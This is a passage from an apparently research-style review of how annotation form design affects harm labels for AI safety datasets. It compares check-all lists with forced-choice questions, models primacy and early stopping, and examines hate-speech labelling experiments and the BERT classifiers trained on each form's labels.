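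The rival explanation is acquiescence, or saying "yes" regardless of the question. Callegaro and colleagues proposed that it could operate instead of deeper thought or alongside it. Smyth and colleagues had already tested one version of this idea, that undecided people might say "yes" to avoid seeming disagreeable. They added a "neutral" or "don't know" answer to two questions, which should have reduced the number of yeses if this were true. The number didn't fall for either question. On the question about which university sports teams students were fans of, the new answer mostly replaced "no" answers.

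This is evidence against acquiescence among undecided students, but weaker evidence against it among careless ones, because someone who clicks "yes" down the whole column without reading has no reason to switch to "neutral". The researchers also worded their questions to mention both answers, for example asking whether each description "does or does not" fit the campus. An annotation form with only the question "Does this post contain hate speech?" lacks that protection, though survey experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it matters.

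Nicolaas and colleagues found more signs of acquiescence when they interviewed people about how they had reached their answers. Almost all the respondents who had answered the poverty questions with little thought had said "yes". One admitted, "To tell you the truth, I just clicked it". People who had thought about a measure and concluded "possibly" or "it depends" also tended to choose "yes", since the form had no option in between. However, the team had planned to draw half of the interviewees from people who had agreed with opposite statements in the earlier survey, so the group was unusually prone to saying "yes". The interviews show that false or doubtful yeses happen, but not how common they are. Nicolaas and colleagues still recommend the yes/no format until others replicate their results.

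Lau and Kennedy tried to settle the dispute by choosing questions for which a false "yes" was unlikely. They reasoned that people may hide a bankruptcy or treatment for addiction but would rarely invent one. If so, the format with the higher numbers must be closer to the truth. They also replaced the plain "Yes" with "Yes, has happened to me", because specific answer options tend to reduce acquiescence.

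This argument is fairly convincing for events like bankruptcy, but less so for the item with the largest gap, being overcharged by a mechanic or repairman. Being overcharged isn't embarrassing, and people can stretch the word "overcharged" to cover any bill they resented. The argument also depends on false yeses coming from a desire to look good or agreeable. Careless clicking would inflate the figures for bankruptcy as easily as for any other item.

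A question with a known answer avoids the need for such assumptions. In 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans which of 12 drinks, including water, they had ever tried. When each drink had its own question, 99% said they had drunk water, but only 93% ticked it on the check-all list. Among adults under 30, 16% left it blank on the list, compared with 4% who didn't say "yes" to the separate question. Check-all lists therefore produce misses even when the right answer is obvious. But because everyone has drunk water, researchers can't use this item to detect false yeses. They would need an option that applies to nobody, or a trustworthy record of who should have said "no".

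The US Census Bureau came closer to such a record when it tested a health insurance question on a sample of about 62,900 addresses (Ericson and Nelson, 2007, *A Comparison of Forced-Choice and Mark-All-That-Apply Formats*). Half the addresses got a forced-choice version, with a yes/no question for each of seven types of insurance, and the other half got a check-all list. About two weeks after a household responded, interviewers phoned to ask more detailed questions, and those answers served as the benchmark. For insurance that people had bought themselves, the check-all estimate was 6.9 points below the benchmark and the forced-choice estimate was 0.1 points below. For insurance through an employer, the check-all estimate was 5.3 points below and the forced-choice estimate was 2.2 points below. Forced choice was significantly closer to the benchmark for almost every type.

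This is good evidence that forced choice gives more accurate totals, but it doesn't show that individual answers are more accurate. Error was measured as the share of false yeses minus the share of false noes, so equal shares would cancel out and look like perfect accuracy. That is acceptable for a national statistic, but not for training a classifier on individual examples. The check-all version also began by asking whether the person had any insurance, so the versions differed in more than format. And the benchmark was itself a set of answers to questions, which may share some of the forced-choice format's tendency towards "yes".

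In 2015, Callegaro and colleagues judged the few validation studies inconclusive. Later experiments by Pew and YouGov strengthen the case that check-all lists miss options that apply, but do little to measure false yeses. Kaplan and colleagues list the lack of known true values as a limitation of their experiment. Forced choice therefore probably recovers options that people overlook on a list, but how many wrong answers it adds is still largely unknown.

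### Which harms a check-all list would lose

The findings of these surveys are only predictions when applied to harm labels. Experiments that vary the format of hate-speech labelling can test them directly.

Check-all lists should undercount secondary harms most. The health insurance test shows why, if we treat having any insurance as equivalent to "unsafe" and the types of insurance as equivalent to harm categories. The two formats found almost the same share of insured people, 86.1% under forced choice and 85.5% on the check-all list. But summing the shares for each type gives about 1.25 types per insured person under forced choice and only 1.09 on the list. People using the list mostly still reported that they had insurance but left out the second type. Some may have said at the start that they were insured and then marked no type, so missing second types may not explain the whole shortfall.

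The example post could lose labels in a similar way. Suppose that every annotator notices the threat, and that after each harm they mark, 70% go on looking and find the next one. Then 70% of annotators label the insult and 49% label the address, so on average they record 2.19 of the three harms. Every annotator still calls the post unsafe, and a post that contains only a threat loses no labels. The 70% is invented, but with any figure below 100%, posts with several harms would lose labels while the verdicts still looked fine. A developer who mainly checks posts with one harm would not notice the missing labels.

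Longer category lists should make undercounting worse. Thomas and Klein asked shoppers about the same five convenience-store products, sometimes alone and sometimes among 10, 15 or 20 products. On check-all lists, shoppers marked an average of 2.28 of the five products when shown alone and 2.04 when shown in a longer list. Under forced choice, the averages were 2.55 and 2.46, not a significant difference. The category lists of BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are about as long as the longer product lists, so adding categories might lead annotators to mark existing ones less often, even if their definitions stay the same.

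Vague categories should show a larger gap than concrete ones. Kaplan and colleagues found their largest gap for opinions about surveys. In the Washington State surveys, the gap was about 18 points per option for descriptions of the campus, but only about 2 for the possessions students had with them. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) repeated the web comparison in *Does “Yes or No” on the Telephone Mean the Same as “Check-All-That-Apply”* and found gaps of 1 to 2.5 points for three fairly factual questions, but nearly 11 for the question about being a sports fan. The most extreme result comes from an earlier Pew experiment, in which 44% ticked "honor and duty are my core values" on a list, but 78% said "yes" to it under forced choice.

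For harm labels, this suggests a larger gap for "Discrimination, Stereotype, Injustice" than for a published home address. Some of that larger gap may come from doubtful labels under forced choice rather than labels the list missed, because a vague category is easier to say "yes" to when it barely applies. Concrete wording also doesn't always prevent a gap. The job-search question asked about specific actions, such as sending out a résumé, and still produced a gap of 10.6 points.

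The two formats should rank categories by frequency in mostly the same order. Thomas and Klein found a correlation of 0.981 between the formats across 182 pairs of endorsement rates. Callegaro and colleagues found the same order in both formats, and in the Pew data only bankruptcy and addiction treatment swapped places. A developer who only wants to know whether hate speech is more common than fraud in a dataset may therefore get the right answer from either format.

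The proportions between categories are much less reliable than their ranking. In the British survey, job creation ranked first among the poverty measures and income support ranked seventh in both formats. But income support got about half as many endorsements as job creation under forced choice, and only about a seventh as many on the check-all list. If a developer used check-all labels to decide how many examples of each harm to collect, the less prominent harms could look far rarer than they are.

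Check-all lists might even misrank a harm that usually accompanies a more striking one. In the insurance test, self-purchased insurance was a clear second under forced choice, at 17.3%. On the check-all list it fell to 10.2%, slightly below both Medicare and Medicaid, the main public programmes. A plausible reason is that many people buy insurance on top of another plan and check only the main one. Privacy violations might drop in the ranking in the same way if they tend to appear in posts that also contain threats.

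When a harm is rare, a gap of a few percentage points can be a large share of the cases. In the Pew survey, 4% of respondents ticked on the check-all list that someone had asked them to pay a bribe, and 6% said so under forced choice. If the higher figure is right, the list missed a third of the cases. In the insurance test, reported coverage through the Department of Veterans Affairs fell by half, from 2.2% to 1.1%. Most harm categories are rare in ordinary content, so comparing percentage points could hide a serious loss of examples.

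### When forced choice could add harms

Rarity also makes false yeses more damaging. Suppose a harm applies to 3% of posts, and forced choice cuts the miss rate from 40% to 10%. That adds correct labels to 0.9% of all posts. If the format also leads annotators to say "yes" to 2% of the posts without the harm, it adds wrong labels to 1.9% of all posts. About two thirds of the extra labels would then be false. In surveys, where options often apply to a third or half of respondents, the same false-yes rate would matter much less.

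An annotator who answers 14 questions about a harmless post has 14 chances to say "yes" by mistake. If the error rate is 1% per category and the errors are independent, 13% of harmless posts get at least one false label. At 5% per category, 51% do. Under the BeaverTails rule for a "safe" verdict, each of these posts would become "unsafe". In practice, errors probably cluster among a few careless annotators or confusing posts, which would reduce the number of posts affected.

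Pew's defence of the higher figures doesn't apply well to harm annotation. It relies on people being reluctant to admit to a bankruptcy or an addiction, and annotators have no such reason to hide the harms in a stranger's post. They may even over-report harm. An annotator on a safety project could reasonably assume that the developer wants to find harm, and that missing a threat is worse than flagging a joke. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", "yes" may feel like the responsible answer when the annotator is undecided. Follow-up questions after every "yes", however, would push the same annotator towards "no".

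The DICES data suggest that false yeses don't always dominate in actual harm labels. The raters' majority vote missed conversations that experts called unsafe far more often than it flagged ones that experts called safe, even though a single "Yes" made a rater's verdict unsafe. The "Unsure" option may have reduced false yeses by giving undecided raters an alternative to "Yes". Taking the majority of more than a hundred raters also removes individual mistakes, many of which would remain in a dataset with one to three annotators per item.

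## How a category's place in the list affects its labels

Annotators using a check-all list probably miss some categories more often than others. Survey respondents often choose an option more when it is near the top of the list, which is called a primacy effect. Sometimes they favour options near the end instead, which is called a recency effect. The evidence for both effects comes from surveys, so applying it to harm labels is a prediction. If the primacy effect does apply, a developer who lists "Hate Speech" near the top and "Privacy Violation" near the bottom will get fewer privacy labels than if "Privacy Violation" were listed higher.

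### Why early options gain

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, expected primacy whenever people read the options for themselves. The first options may set the standard by which people judge the rest. People also think harder about the early options, because they are still holding those in mind when they reach the later ones. Much of that extra thinking goes into finding reasons to choose an option. A satisficer also takes the first acceptable option and moves on. Krosnick and Alwin expected this most often when the list is long and several options fit about equally well. Harm lists tend to have both features.

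An annotator who satisfices can put harms in the wrong category as well as miss them. If "Hate Speech" comes before "Discrimination" in the list, the annotator may choose it for an insult without checking whether "Discrimination" fits better.

Krosnick and Alwin tested for primacy in the 1984 General Social Survey, a long-running US interview survey. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked which three were the most desirable. The analysis covered 905 people who saw the standard order and 446 who saw it reversed. The share who chose honesty fell from 65.7% to 48.4% when it moved from third place to eleventh. Good manners fell from 26.4% to 10.1% when it moved from first place to last, and being considerate rose from 24.9% to 39.5% when it moved from eleventh place to third. But the share who chose being neat and clean hardly changed when it moved from fourth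 place to tenth.

The effects were generally larger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, which fits the satisficing explanation. People who saw the standard order were better educated than the others, but Krosnick and Alwin think this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

Unlike a check-all list, the task also required everyone to name exactly three qualities, so each extra choice of an early quality meant one fewer choice of a later one. On a check-all list, marking an early item leaves people free to mark later ones. This could weaken the order effect, but people who stop early can also mark too few items overall.

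### When late options gain

When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts the listener's thoughts about the one before. The longest pause usually comes after the last option, so Krosnick and Alwin expected listeners to choose late options more often. Annotators nearly always read their lists, but those who use a screen reader might also favor late options, although they can replay the list, unlike telephone survey respondents.

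The effect of an option's position also depends on whether the option seems plausible. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, treat each option as a small argument that people think about more carefully when it comes early. More thought produces more reasons to choose a plausible option but more objections to an implausible one, so an implausible option should do better near the end. On this account, putting "Terrorism" at the top of a harm list wouldn't fill the dataset with false terrorism labels, because most annotators would reject the category for most posts.

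For borderline posts, the same position could push annotators in opposite directions. Someone inclined to see a joke as hateful would find more reasons to say so if "Hate Speech" came first, while someone inclined to excuse it would find more reasons not to. The average might then show no order effect even though position had changed many individual labels. Schwarz and Hippler report preliminary support for this cancellation from old German opinion polls, but they call for better-controlled experiments. The polls compared different questions in different formats.

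They also describe an order effect that doesn't depend on low effort. In a German survey from 1970, people were more likely to call potatoes or noodles typically German if rice came before them on the list, because rice made the other foods seem more German by comparison. Similarly, an insult might seem mild to an annotator who has just read a category about the sexual abuse of children. If the severe categories come first, this contrast would look like primacy, but it would affect even annotators who read every word. Forced choice might not remove it, because similar contrasts appeared when people had to rate every item.

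### Where people look

For a long time, researchers had only survey answers as evidence that people don't read to the end of a list. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, tested this by recording people's eye movements while they filled in a web survey. People spent more time looking at the first few options than at those near the end, and some took such shortcuts more than others. They were also reluctant to read definitions that were one click away, so many annotators may never see a harm guide's rule about home addresses if the guide is behind a link.

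In a small study, Kaminska and Foulsham (2014), *Real-world Eye-tracking in Face-to-face and Web Modes*, found that 75 to 80% of people skipped at least one option across questions, but only around 10% never looked at the last two options on a list of 12. This suggests that people often jump around a list or skim it, rather than simply reading down to a point and stopping.

Eye movements alone can't show that position caused the choice. People may look longer at an early option because they have already decided to choose it. But an annotator can't judge a category without looking at it, so the unread options are good evidence that annotators left some categories blank without judging them.

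### How large the effect is

In the Washington State web surveys, Smyth and colleagues showed some check-all lists in both original and reversed order. Students who took no longer than the average time selected options significantly more often when they appeared in the first three positions than in the last three on eight of ten questions. Slower students did so on only one. About two thirds of check-all respondents were in the faster group, so the effect wasn't limited to a few careless students. Again, though, the researchers didn't assign students to answer slowly.

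Nicolaas and colleagues looked for the same pattern on their two eight-item lists and found no difference between fast and slow respondents. But their test was weak, because they didn't reverse the lists and counted primacy only when someone chose nothing from the bottom half. The most popular way to reduce poverty, job creation, came last, and 78% of people ticked it. Those people must have reached the end of the list, but they couldn't count as showing primacy, however much they favoured early options.

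The Pew experiments compared both formats while varying the order of the items. Lau and Kennedy measured primacy as the endorsement rate of the item listed first minus that of the item listed last.

| What people answered about | Check-all list (percentage points) | Forced choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal traits | 14.4 | -1.4 |
| Political traits | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Misfortunes in the family | 6.6 | 6.4 |
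| Own misfortunes | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Average over 21 earlier and current surveys | 3 | 0 |

The personal traits fit the theory well, because the effect was large on the list and disappeared when every trait needed an answer. The family misfortunes don't, because the effect was as large under forced choice, where people couldn't stop early, as it was on the list. Something else must have caused the effect under forced choice, such as fading attention or comparison with earlier items. The averages in the last row are weaker evidence for a difference between formats, because the archived check-all and forced-choice questions mostly covered different topics.

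List length doesn't explain the variation either. Nicolaas and colleagues point out that Thomas and Klein found primacy with as few as five options but none with 20. Primacy does occur, but it varies too much for anyone to apply a survey's figure to a harm list. The personal traits may be the closest match to vague categories such as "Discrimination, Stereotype, Injustice", but that is a guess.

### A model of stopping early

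A simple model shows how many applicable labels early stopping could miss. Suppose the categories for the threat, insult and address in the example post are at positions 2, 7 and 12 in a check-all list of 14. The annotator reads from the top and recognises each applicable category they read with probability 0.9. They always read on until they mark a first category, and then continue to each next option with probability 0.9. They never mark a category that doesn't apply.

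The annotator always reaches the threat, so the chance of marking it is 0.90.

The annotator can reach the insult in two ways. If they marked the threat (probability 0.9), they must continue for five more options, which has probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If they missed the threat (probability 0.1), they read on for certain. The chance of marking the insult is therefore:

0.9 × (0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1) ≈ 0.57

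For the address, the annotator may have marked the threat and continued for ten options, missed the threat but marked the insult and continued for five, or missed both:

0.9 × (0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9⁵ + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.34

In the model, the annotator records 1.8 of the three harms on average, whereas someone who always read the whole list would record 2.7. An annotator who marks the threat has a 31% chance of marking the address, while one who misses the threat has a 57% chance, because they are still looking for something to mark. Early stopping could therefore make threats and leaked addresses seem to occur together less often than they do.

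The result depends heavily on the probability of reading on:

| Probability of going on to each next option | Threat (position 2) | Insult (position 7) | Address (position 12) | Harms recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 2.6 |
| 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.8 |

The survey evidence suggests a smaller loss than the bottom row. If 90% of the people in the eye-tracking study got as far as the eleventh option, and they read straight down, the probability of continuing from each option to the next was about 0.99. The British poverty list also suggests a figure above 0.90, since at 0.90 someone who ticked the first measure would have had only a 48% chance of reaching the eighth. But annotators who have already read hundreds of upsetting posts may well stop sooner than these survey respondents did.

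The spacing of the harms also matters, because in this model the annotator is more likely to miss a harm the further it is from the first one marked. With the harms at positions 1, 3 and 5, as in the BeaverTails guide, the same annotator would record about 2.3 of them even at a probability of 0.90.

### What random order can and cannot do

Survey designers commonly randomise the order of the options. Suppose the form shuffles only the three relevant categories among positions 2, 7 and 12. The annotator then has a 60% chance of marking each harm, but still records 1.8 harms on average, because the fall in the threat's chance of being marked equals the combined rise for the insult and the address.

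If the form shuffles all 14 categories, each harm has a 67% chance of being labeled, and the average rises to 2.0 of the three harms. The improvement is small and occurs because harms in random places are on average less than four positions apart, instead of five. The annotator still misses a third of the harms. Krosnick and Alwin likewise argued in 1987 that random order in surveys turns the position effect into unreliability but leaves individual answers distorted.

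Random order does make comparisons between categories fairer. Privacy violations no longer look rarer than threats just because they are lower on the screen. It can also help when several people label each post, if each sees a different order. Suppose three annotators work independently and a majority vote decides each category. With the fixed list, the vote keeps the threat 97% of the time, the insult 60% and the address 27%. With a separate random order for each annotator, the vote keeps each harm 74% of the time, and the average number of harms kept rises from 1.8 to 2.2. If all three annotators see the same shuffled list, they are all more likely to miss whichever harm is near the bottom.

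Krosnick and Alwin considered randomisation costly. Software has mostly removed that cost, but annotators who label hundreds of posts, unlike people answering a short survey, learn where each box is. A new order for every post would make them search for the box each time. Giving each annotator one fixed random order would probably avoid most of this searching, but it would also give each annotator a different persistent bias.

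### Testing for position effects in existing data

If annotators stop early on a fixed check-all list, they should miss a lower category more often when the post also contains a harm listed higher up. When two categories overlap, they should also choose the earlier one for some posts that fit the later one better. Both effects should be stronger among annotators who work fast.

When a list's order is fixed, researchers can't separate the effect of a category's position from other influences on how often it is marked. If privacy labels are rare, the reason could be that privacy is twelfth on the list, that annotators find privacy violations hard to recognise, or that few posts violate anyone's privacy. If the software shuffled the list and saved the order, researchers can compare how often annotators marked the same category in high and low positions, as Lau and Kennedy did. If a project reversed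 or rearranged its list partway through, researchers can make only a rougher comparison, because the mix of posts may have changed at the same time.

Researchers can test for position effects even with a fixed list if careful reviewers have relabelled some of the posts. They could take posts that contain a leaked address and one other harm, then compare how often annotators miss the address when the other harm is above it on the list and when it is below. In the model with a probability of 0.90, annotators mark an address at position 12 only 37% of the time if the post also contains a threat, which is at position 2, but 90% of the time if the other harm is at position 14.

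A threat might also distract people from an address, regardless of where the two categories appear in the list. Lists that put the more striking harm lower can help distinguish distraction from early stopping. The BeaverTails guide lists hate speech before violence. If annotators used a check-all list in that order, early stopping would make them miss threats in posts that also contain insults, while distraction would make them miss the insults.

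Researchers should run these tests on posts with several harms, because an average over the whole dataset could hide the effect. Suppose one in ten posts with a leaked address also contains a threat and an insult, and the rest contain only the address. The overall miss rate for privacy would be about 16%, not far above the 10% caused by recognition failures. But in the posts with all three harms, annotators would miss the address 66% of the time.

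AEGIS2.0 might allow a test of whether a category's place in the list affects its labels, but researchers would need each annotator's answers and the order in which the categories appeared on the screen. Annotators were told to select as few categories as possible, so the test should use pairs of categories that barely overlap, such as threats and personal details.

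## Experiments that varied the format of hate-speech labelling

Existing datasets rarely show how annotators would have labelled the same posts on a different form. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning annotators to different forms. Largely the same team ran the two published experiments of this kind on harm labels. Both experiments used tweets and covered only two harms, hate speech and offensive language.

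### One best category or two linked questions

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment, in which 1,007 annotators recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific each labelled 20 tweets. The slides *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues) describe six versions of the form. One version listed hate speech, offensive language and neither on a single screen and told annotators to click the category that "best applies". Another asked first whether the tweet contained hate speech, and asked about offensive language only after a "no". A third asked about offensive language first, and about hate speech only after a "yes". The other three repeated these versions with an added "don't know" answer.

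*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment and gives the shares of tweets that annotators put in each category. The last column below is the remainder of the 100%, which may include some "don't know" answers.

| Form | Hate speech | Offensive language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, best category | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
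| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

The experiment shows how annotators divided tweets among three exclusive categories, so it can't test whether they leave out a second harm. The single screen accepted only one answer, unlike a check-all list, and the two-screen versions didn't collect two independent answers. On the form that began with offensive language, annotators reached the hate-speech question only if they answered "yes" to the first question. In the table, hate speech is still more common than offensive language, which is possible only if "offensive" there means "offensive but not hateful". The drop in offensive labels when the task took two screens therefore doesn't contradict the prediction that separate questions recover missed harms.

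Asking about hate speech first mostly moved tweets from "offensive" to "hateful" and left the share labelled neither about the same. Asking about offensive language first raised the share labelled neither by 8 points. Both orders increased the answer that ended the work on a tweet, which was "yes" when the first question was about hate speech and "no" when it was about offensive language. This fits motivated misreporting, but it also fits annotators answering honestly. An annotator who thinks of offensive language as something milder than hate speech might answer "no" to the first question about a hateful tweet, and would then not be asked whether it was hateful.

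Eckman and colleagues (2024) report that fewer than 3% of the annotators who were offered a "don't know" option chose it, and that the overall distribution of labels didn't change. They take this as a preliminary sign that the option doesn't encourage satisficing. They also cite a project by Bassignana and Plank in which annotators could flag uncertain labels. Annotators used the flag more in some kinds of text, and the model performed worse on those same kinds. A rarely used option could therefore still be informative, although Beck considers its value unclear. With only twenty tweets and three categories, annotators had few reasons to give up, so the result may not hold for someone who faces 14 overlapping harms.

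The order of the tweets had a larger effect than the form. According to the slides, annotators called the same middling tweets hate speech 51% of the time after a less hateful tweet, but only 33% of the time after a more hateful one. The largest difference between forms was 7.3 points. A format experiment therefore needs to use comparable post orders across groups, or the effect of a few extreme early posts could be mistaken for an effect of the question.

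### Five forms for the same 3,000 tweets

Kern and colleagues designed the second experiment to test how an annotation form affects the models trained on its labels. They use the term "annotation sensitivity" for the influence of data collection methods on the labels and on the performance and predictions of the resulting models.

Kern and colleagues took 3,000 English tweets from a corpus of 25,000 that Davidson and colleagues had published in 2017. Three people had already labelled each tweet for that corpus, and Kern and colleagues used those labels only to choose a sample with varying levels of disagreement. The earlier annotators had been unanimous on 1,075 of the 3,000 tweets. Most of the sample was therefore borderline, and the labelling format may matter less on ordinary content, where more posts are clearly harmless.

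In November and December 2022, 917 people in the United States each labelled up to 50 tweets through Prolific. They earned a fixed hourly wage above the federal minimum. Each person read a tutorial with definitions and examples, then used one of five randomly assigned forms. On every form, three different people labelled each tweet for each harm.

| Form | What annotators did | Offensive language | Hate speech |
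|---|---|---|---|
| A | Marked hate speech, offensive language, both or neither on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | For each tweet, answered about hate speech, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | For each tweet, answered about offensive language, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Judged all their tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Judged all their tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

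Form A is a check-all list, and the other four forms are forced-choice. Annotators applied each label least often on form A, where they recorded an average of 0.78 harms per tweet, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 on the other forms. The gap between form A and the average of the other four was 6.1 percentage points for offensive language and 4.0 for hate speech, slightly less than the 7 or 8 points typical of the larger survey experiments.

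This is the best direct evidence that the undercounting found in surveys also occurs in harm labelling. The test was fairly demanding because the list was too short for annotators to overlook an option, and those who found nothing had to mark "neither", so a blank form could not be mistaken for a judgment that no label applied.

### Low effort or a narrower reading

Kern and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low rates on the check-all list but say their data can't distinguish between them. Annotators may have satisficed by marking one label when two applied, perhaps favouring hate speech because its button came first. Or seeing both categories together may have made annotators focus on how the categories differ, an effect psychologists call distinction bias.

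The label rates don't fit a simple primacy effect very well. If annotators had marked the first option that fitted and then stopped, offensive language would have lost labels and hate speech would have lost none. But both rates were lower on the check-all list than on form B, which also put hate speech first. Offensive-language labels fell by 7.2 percentage points and hate-speech labels by 2.8, relative drops of about 12% and 9%. The larger drop for the second option is consistent with early stopping, but something else must have reduced the labels for the first. Kern and colleagues regret not including a sixth form with the buttons reversed, which would have measured the effect of position.

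The tutorial may have encouraged annotators to choose between the two harms. It defined offensive language as language that is highly offensive to some people but "does not meet the requirements of hate speech". By that definition, no tweet can be both. Yet annotators were also told that some tweets contain both, and were shown an example. An annotator who took the definition literally would mark a hateful tweet only as hate speech, even after reading the tweet carefully. The contradiction is easier to notice with two boxes side by side than on two separate screens, so some of the missing offensive labels may come from careful reading of the instructions.

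Researchers could narrow this down with the published dataset, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, which includes every annotator's answer on both harms. If the check-all list lost labels mainly because fewer tweets got both labels, annotators were probably choosing between the harms, whether to save effort or to follow the definition. If more tweets got no label, neither motive would fully explain the loss. Testing for low effort would be harder, because the dataset records how long each annotator was connected to the task but not how long they spent on each tweet.

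### Asking about one harm before another

Forms B and C differ only in which harm came first for each tweet, and their label rates are almost the same. The rate for hate speech was 29.6% when it came first and 28.2% when it came second. For offensive language, the rates were 58.5% and 58.8%. Kern and colleagues report the difference for hate speech as highly significant (t = 5.93), but this is hard to reconcile with the table. A gap of 1.4 points between two groups of about 9,000 labels gives a t of about 2 if all the labels are independent, and allowing for several labels from the same person normally makes t smaller. The gap may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

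In the 2022 experiment, swapping the questions changed the hate-speech rate by 7.3 points. Those earlier forms skipped the second question after certain answers, while forms B and C always asked both. Making the second question depend on the first may therefore have affected the rate more than the order did. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the two experiments also used different tweets. Still, it gives designers a reason to be wary of forms that ask about specific harms only after an annotator answers yes to a general question about harm.

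Order mattered more when annotators finished one harm for all their tweets before starting the next. On forms D and E, annotators labelled each harm more often in the first pass than in the second (33.5% against 31.8% for hate speech, and 59.0% against 54.4% for offensive language). Kern and colleagues suspect that boredom and fatigue affected the second pass, but they didn't test this. The 2024 study of order effects also found a modest decline over a session.

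Fatigue, or the tedium of reading the same tweets again, seems to explain the results from forms D and E better than the idea that annotators saw no need to call a tweet offensive after calling it hateful. Annotators using form B also judged hate speech first, but their offensive labels didn't drop.

The first pass on form D produced the most hate-speech labels, 3.9 points more than form B. Annotators on both forms judged hate speech before offensive language, but those on form D had to finish up to 50 tweets before they could label any of them offensive. Some may have used the hate-speech label to object to tweets that were merely crude, in which case some of the extra labels on form D are false.

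### Models trained on each form

Kern and colleagues then used the labels from each form to train separate classifiers for offensive language and hate speech. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. The researchers trained every classifier on the same 2,250 tweets, keeping all three annotators' labels as separate examples. The other 750 tweets formed the test set, with labels from all five forms. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting points and averaged the results.

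They report two measures, balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful tweets that the model flags and the share of harmless tweets that it doesn't flag. A model that flags nothing scores 0.5, however rare harmful tweets are. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model scores a random harmful tweet higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike balanced accuracy, it doesn't depend on the score threshold for flagging tweets.

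| Training labels | Offensive language, balanced accuracy | Offensive language, ROC-AUC | Hate speech, balanced accuracy | Hate speech, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (check-all) | 0.772 | 0.846 | 0.690 | 0.806 |
| B | 0.792 | 0.866 | 0.704 | 0.803 |
| C | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.681 | 0.800 |
| D | 0.797 | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.801 |
| E | 0.794 | 0.863 | 0.696 | 0.794 |

For offensive language, the model trained on check-all labels had the lowest ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy. Its balanced accuracy was 2 points below the next-lowest model and 3 points below the best. For hate speech, it had the highest ROC-AUC, but only by 0.003, and it came fourth out of five on balanced accuracy. A model that ranks tweets well but flags too few of them can have a high ROC-AUC and a low balanced accuracy. That may have happened here, since the check-all list produced the fewest hate-speech labels, but the published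 averages aren't enough to confirm it.

The differences for hate speech are too small to rank the forms. Averaging ten training runs reduces random variation from training, but all ten runs used the same annotators' labels. New annotators using the same forms could easily change a lead of 0.003.

The differences between the models' predictions are clearer. Kern and colleagues measured agreement between models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On offensive language, the four models trained on forced-choice labels agreed closely, with alphas between 0.86 and 0.90. The check-all model agreed with them much less, at 0.68 to 0.75. On hate speech, the check-all model did not stand out from the others. Switching from forced choice to a check-all list would therefore noticeably change an offensive-language filter's decisions, even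 though the two overall scores are only a few points apart.

The form used to label the test set also affected the models' scores. Offensive-language models scored below average on test labels from the check-all list, whichever form had supplied their training labels. Hate-speech models scored highest on check-all test labels. Models didn't do better on test labels from the form they were trained on, so learning patterns specific to one form can't explain these results. The check-all labels for hate speech were apparently the easiest to predict, but they weren't necessarily the most accurate. If annotators used the hate-speech label only for tweets with obvious slurs, a model could learn that rule easily and still miss subtler hatred.

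### Which labels are right

The experiment has no set of known correct labels, so a higher score on its test set means closer agreement with other crowdworkers. Kern and colleagues don't treat the 2017 labels as correct either, partly because that project had made hate speech and offensive language mutually exclusive. They argue that if each tweet has one true label, differences between forms are errors. If the forms produce equally valid labels, then a researcher who changes the form changes the concept the model learns.

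*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) expresses this distinction as a statistical model. In its simplest version, a label is the true value plus error from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies and passing circumstances such as tiredness. An extended version lets the true value differ between annotators, which suits subjective tasks such as judging hate speech. The paper also presents a way to check which version fits a dataset better, and applies it to a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

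Applying this to question formats would require data that neither experiment collected. Each annotator used only one form, so nobody knows whether a person who left "offensive" blank on the check-all list would have said "yes" to a separate question. If the same people labelled the same tweets on both forms, some weeks apart, researchers could see who changed their answers and ask them why. This would distinguish annotators who had missed something by mistake from those who had understood the question differently, for example by thinking they had to choose between labels.

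In 2023, Kern and colleagues concluded that their results "do not clearly demonstrate the superiority of any of the five conditions". Eckman and colleagues are more confident in their 2024 paper, which shares two authors with the 2023 report. They compare forms A and B, say that models trained on form B did better "across several metrics", and present this as a clear example of survey findings applying to labelling and improving training data. The comparison is accurate, since form B's models did better on three of the four measures, but it leaves out form C. That form splits the questions in the same way but in the opposite order, and its models did worse than the check-all models on both hate-speech measures.

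The earlier conclusion seems closer to the evidence. Splitting the questions raised label rates and improved the offensive-language models in every comparison, but it didn't consistently improve the hate-speech models. It is unknown whether the labels themselves improved, because that depends on how many of the extra labels are correct.

### Later studies and the missing test on long lists

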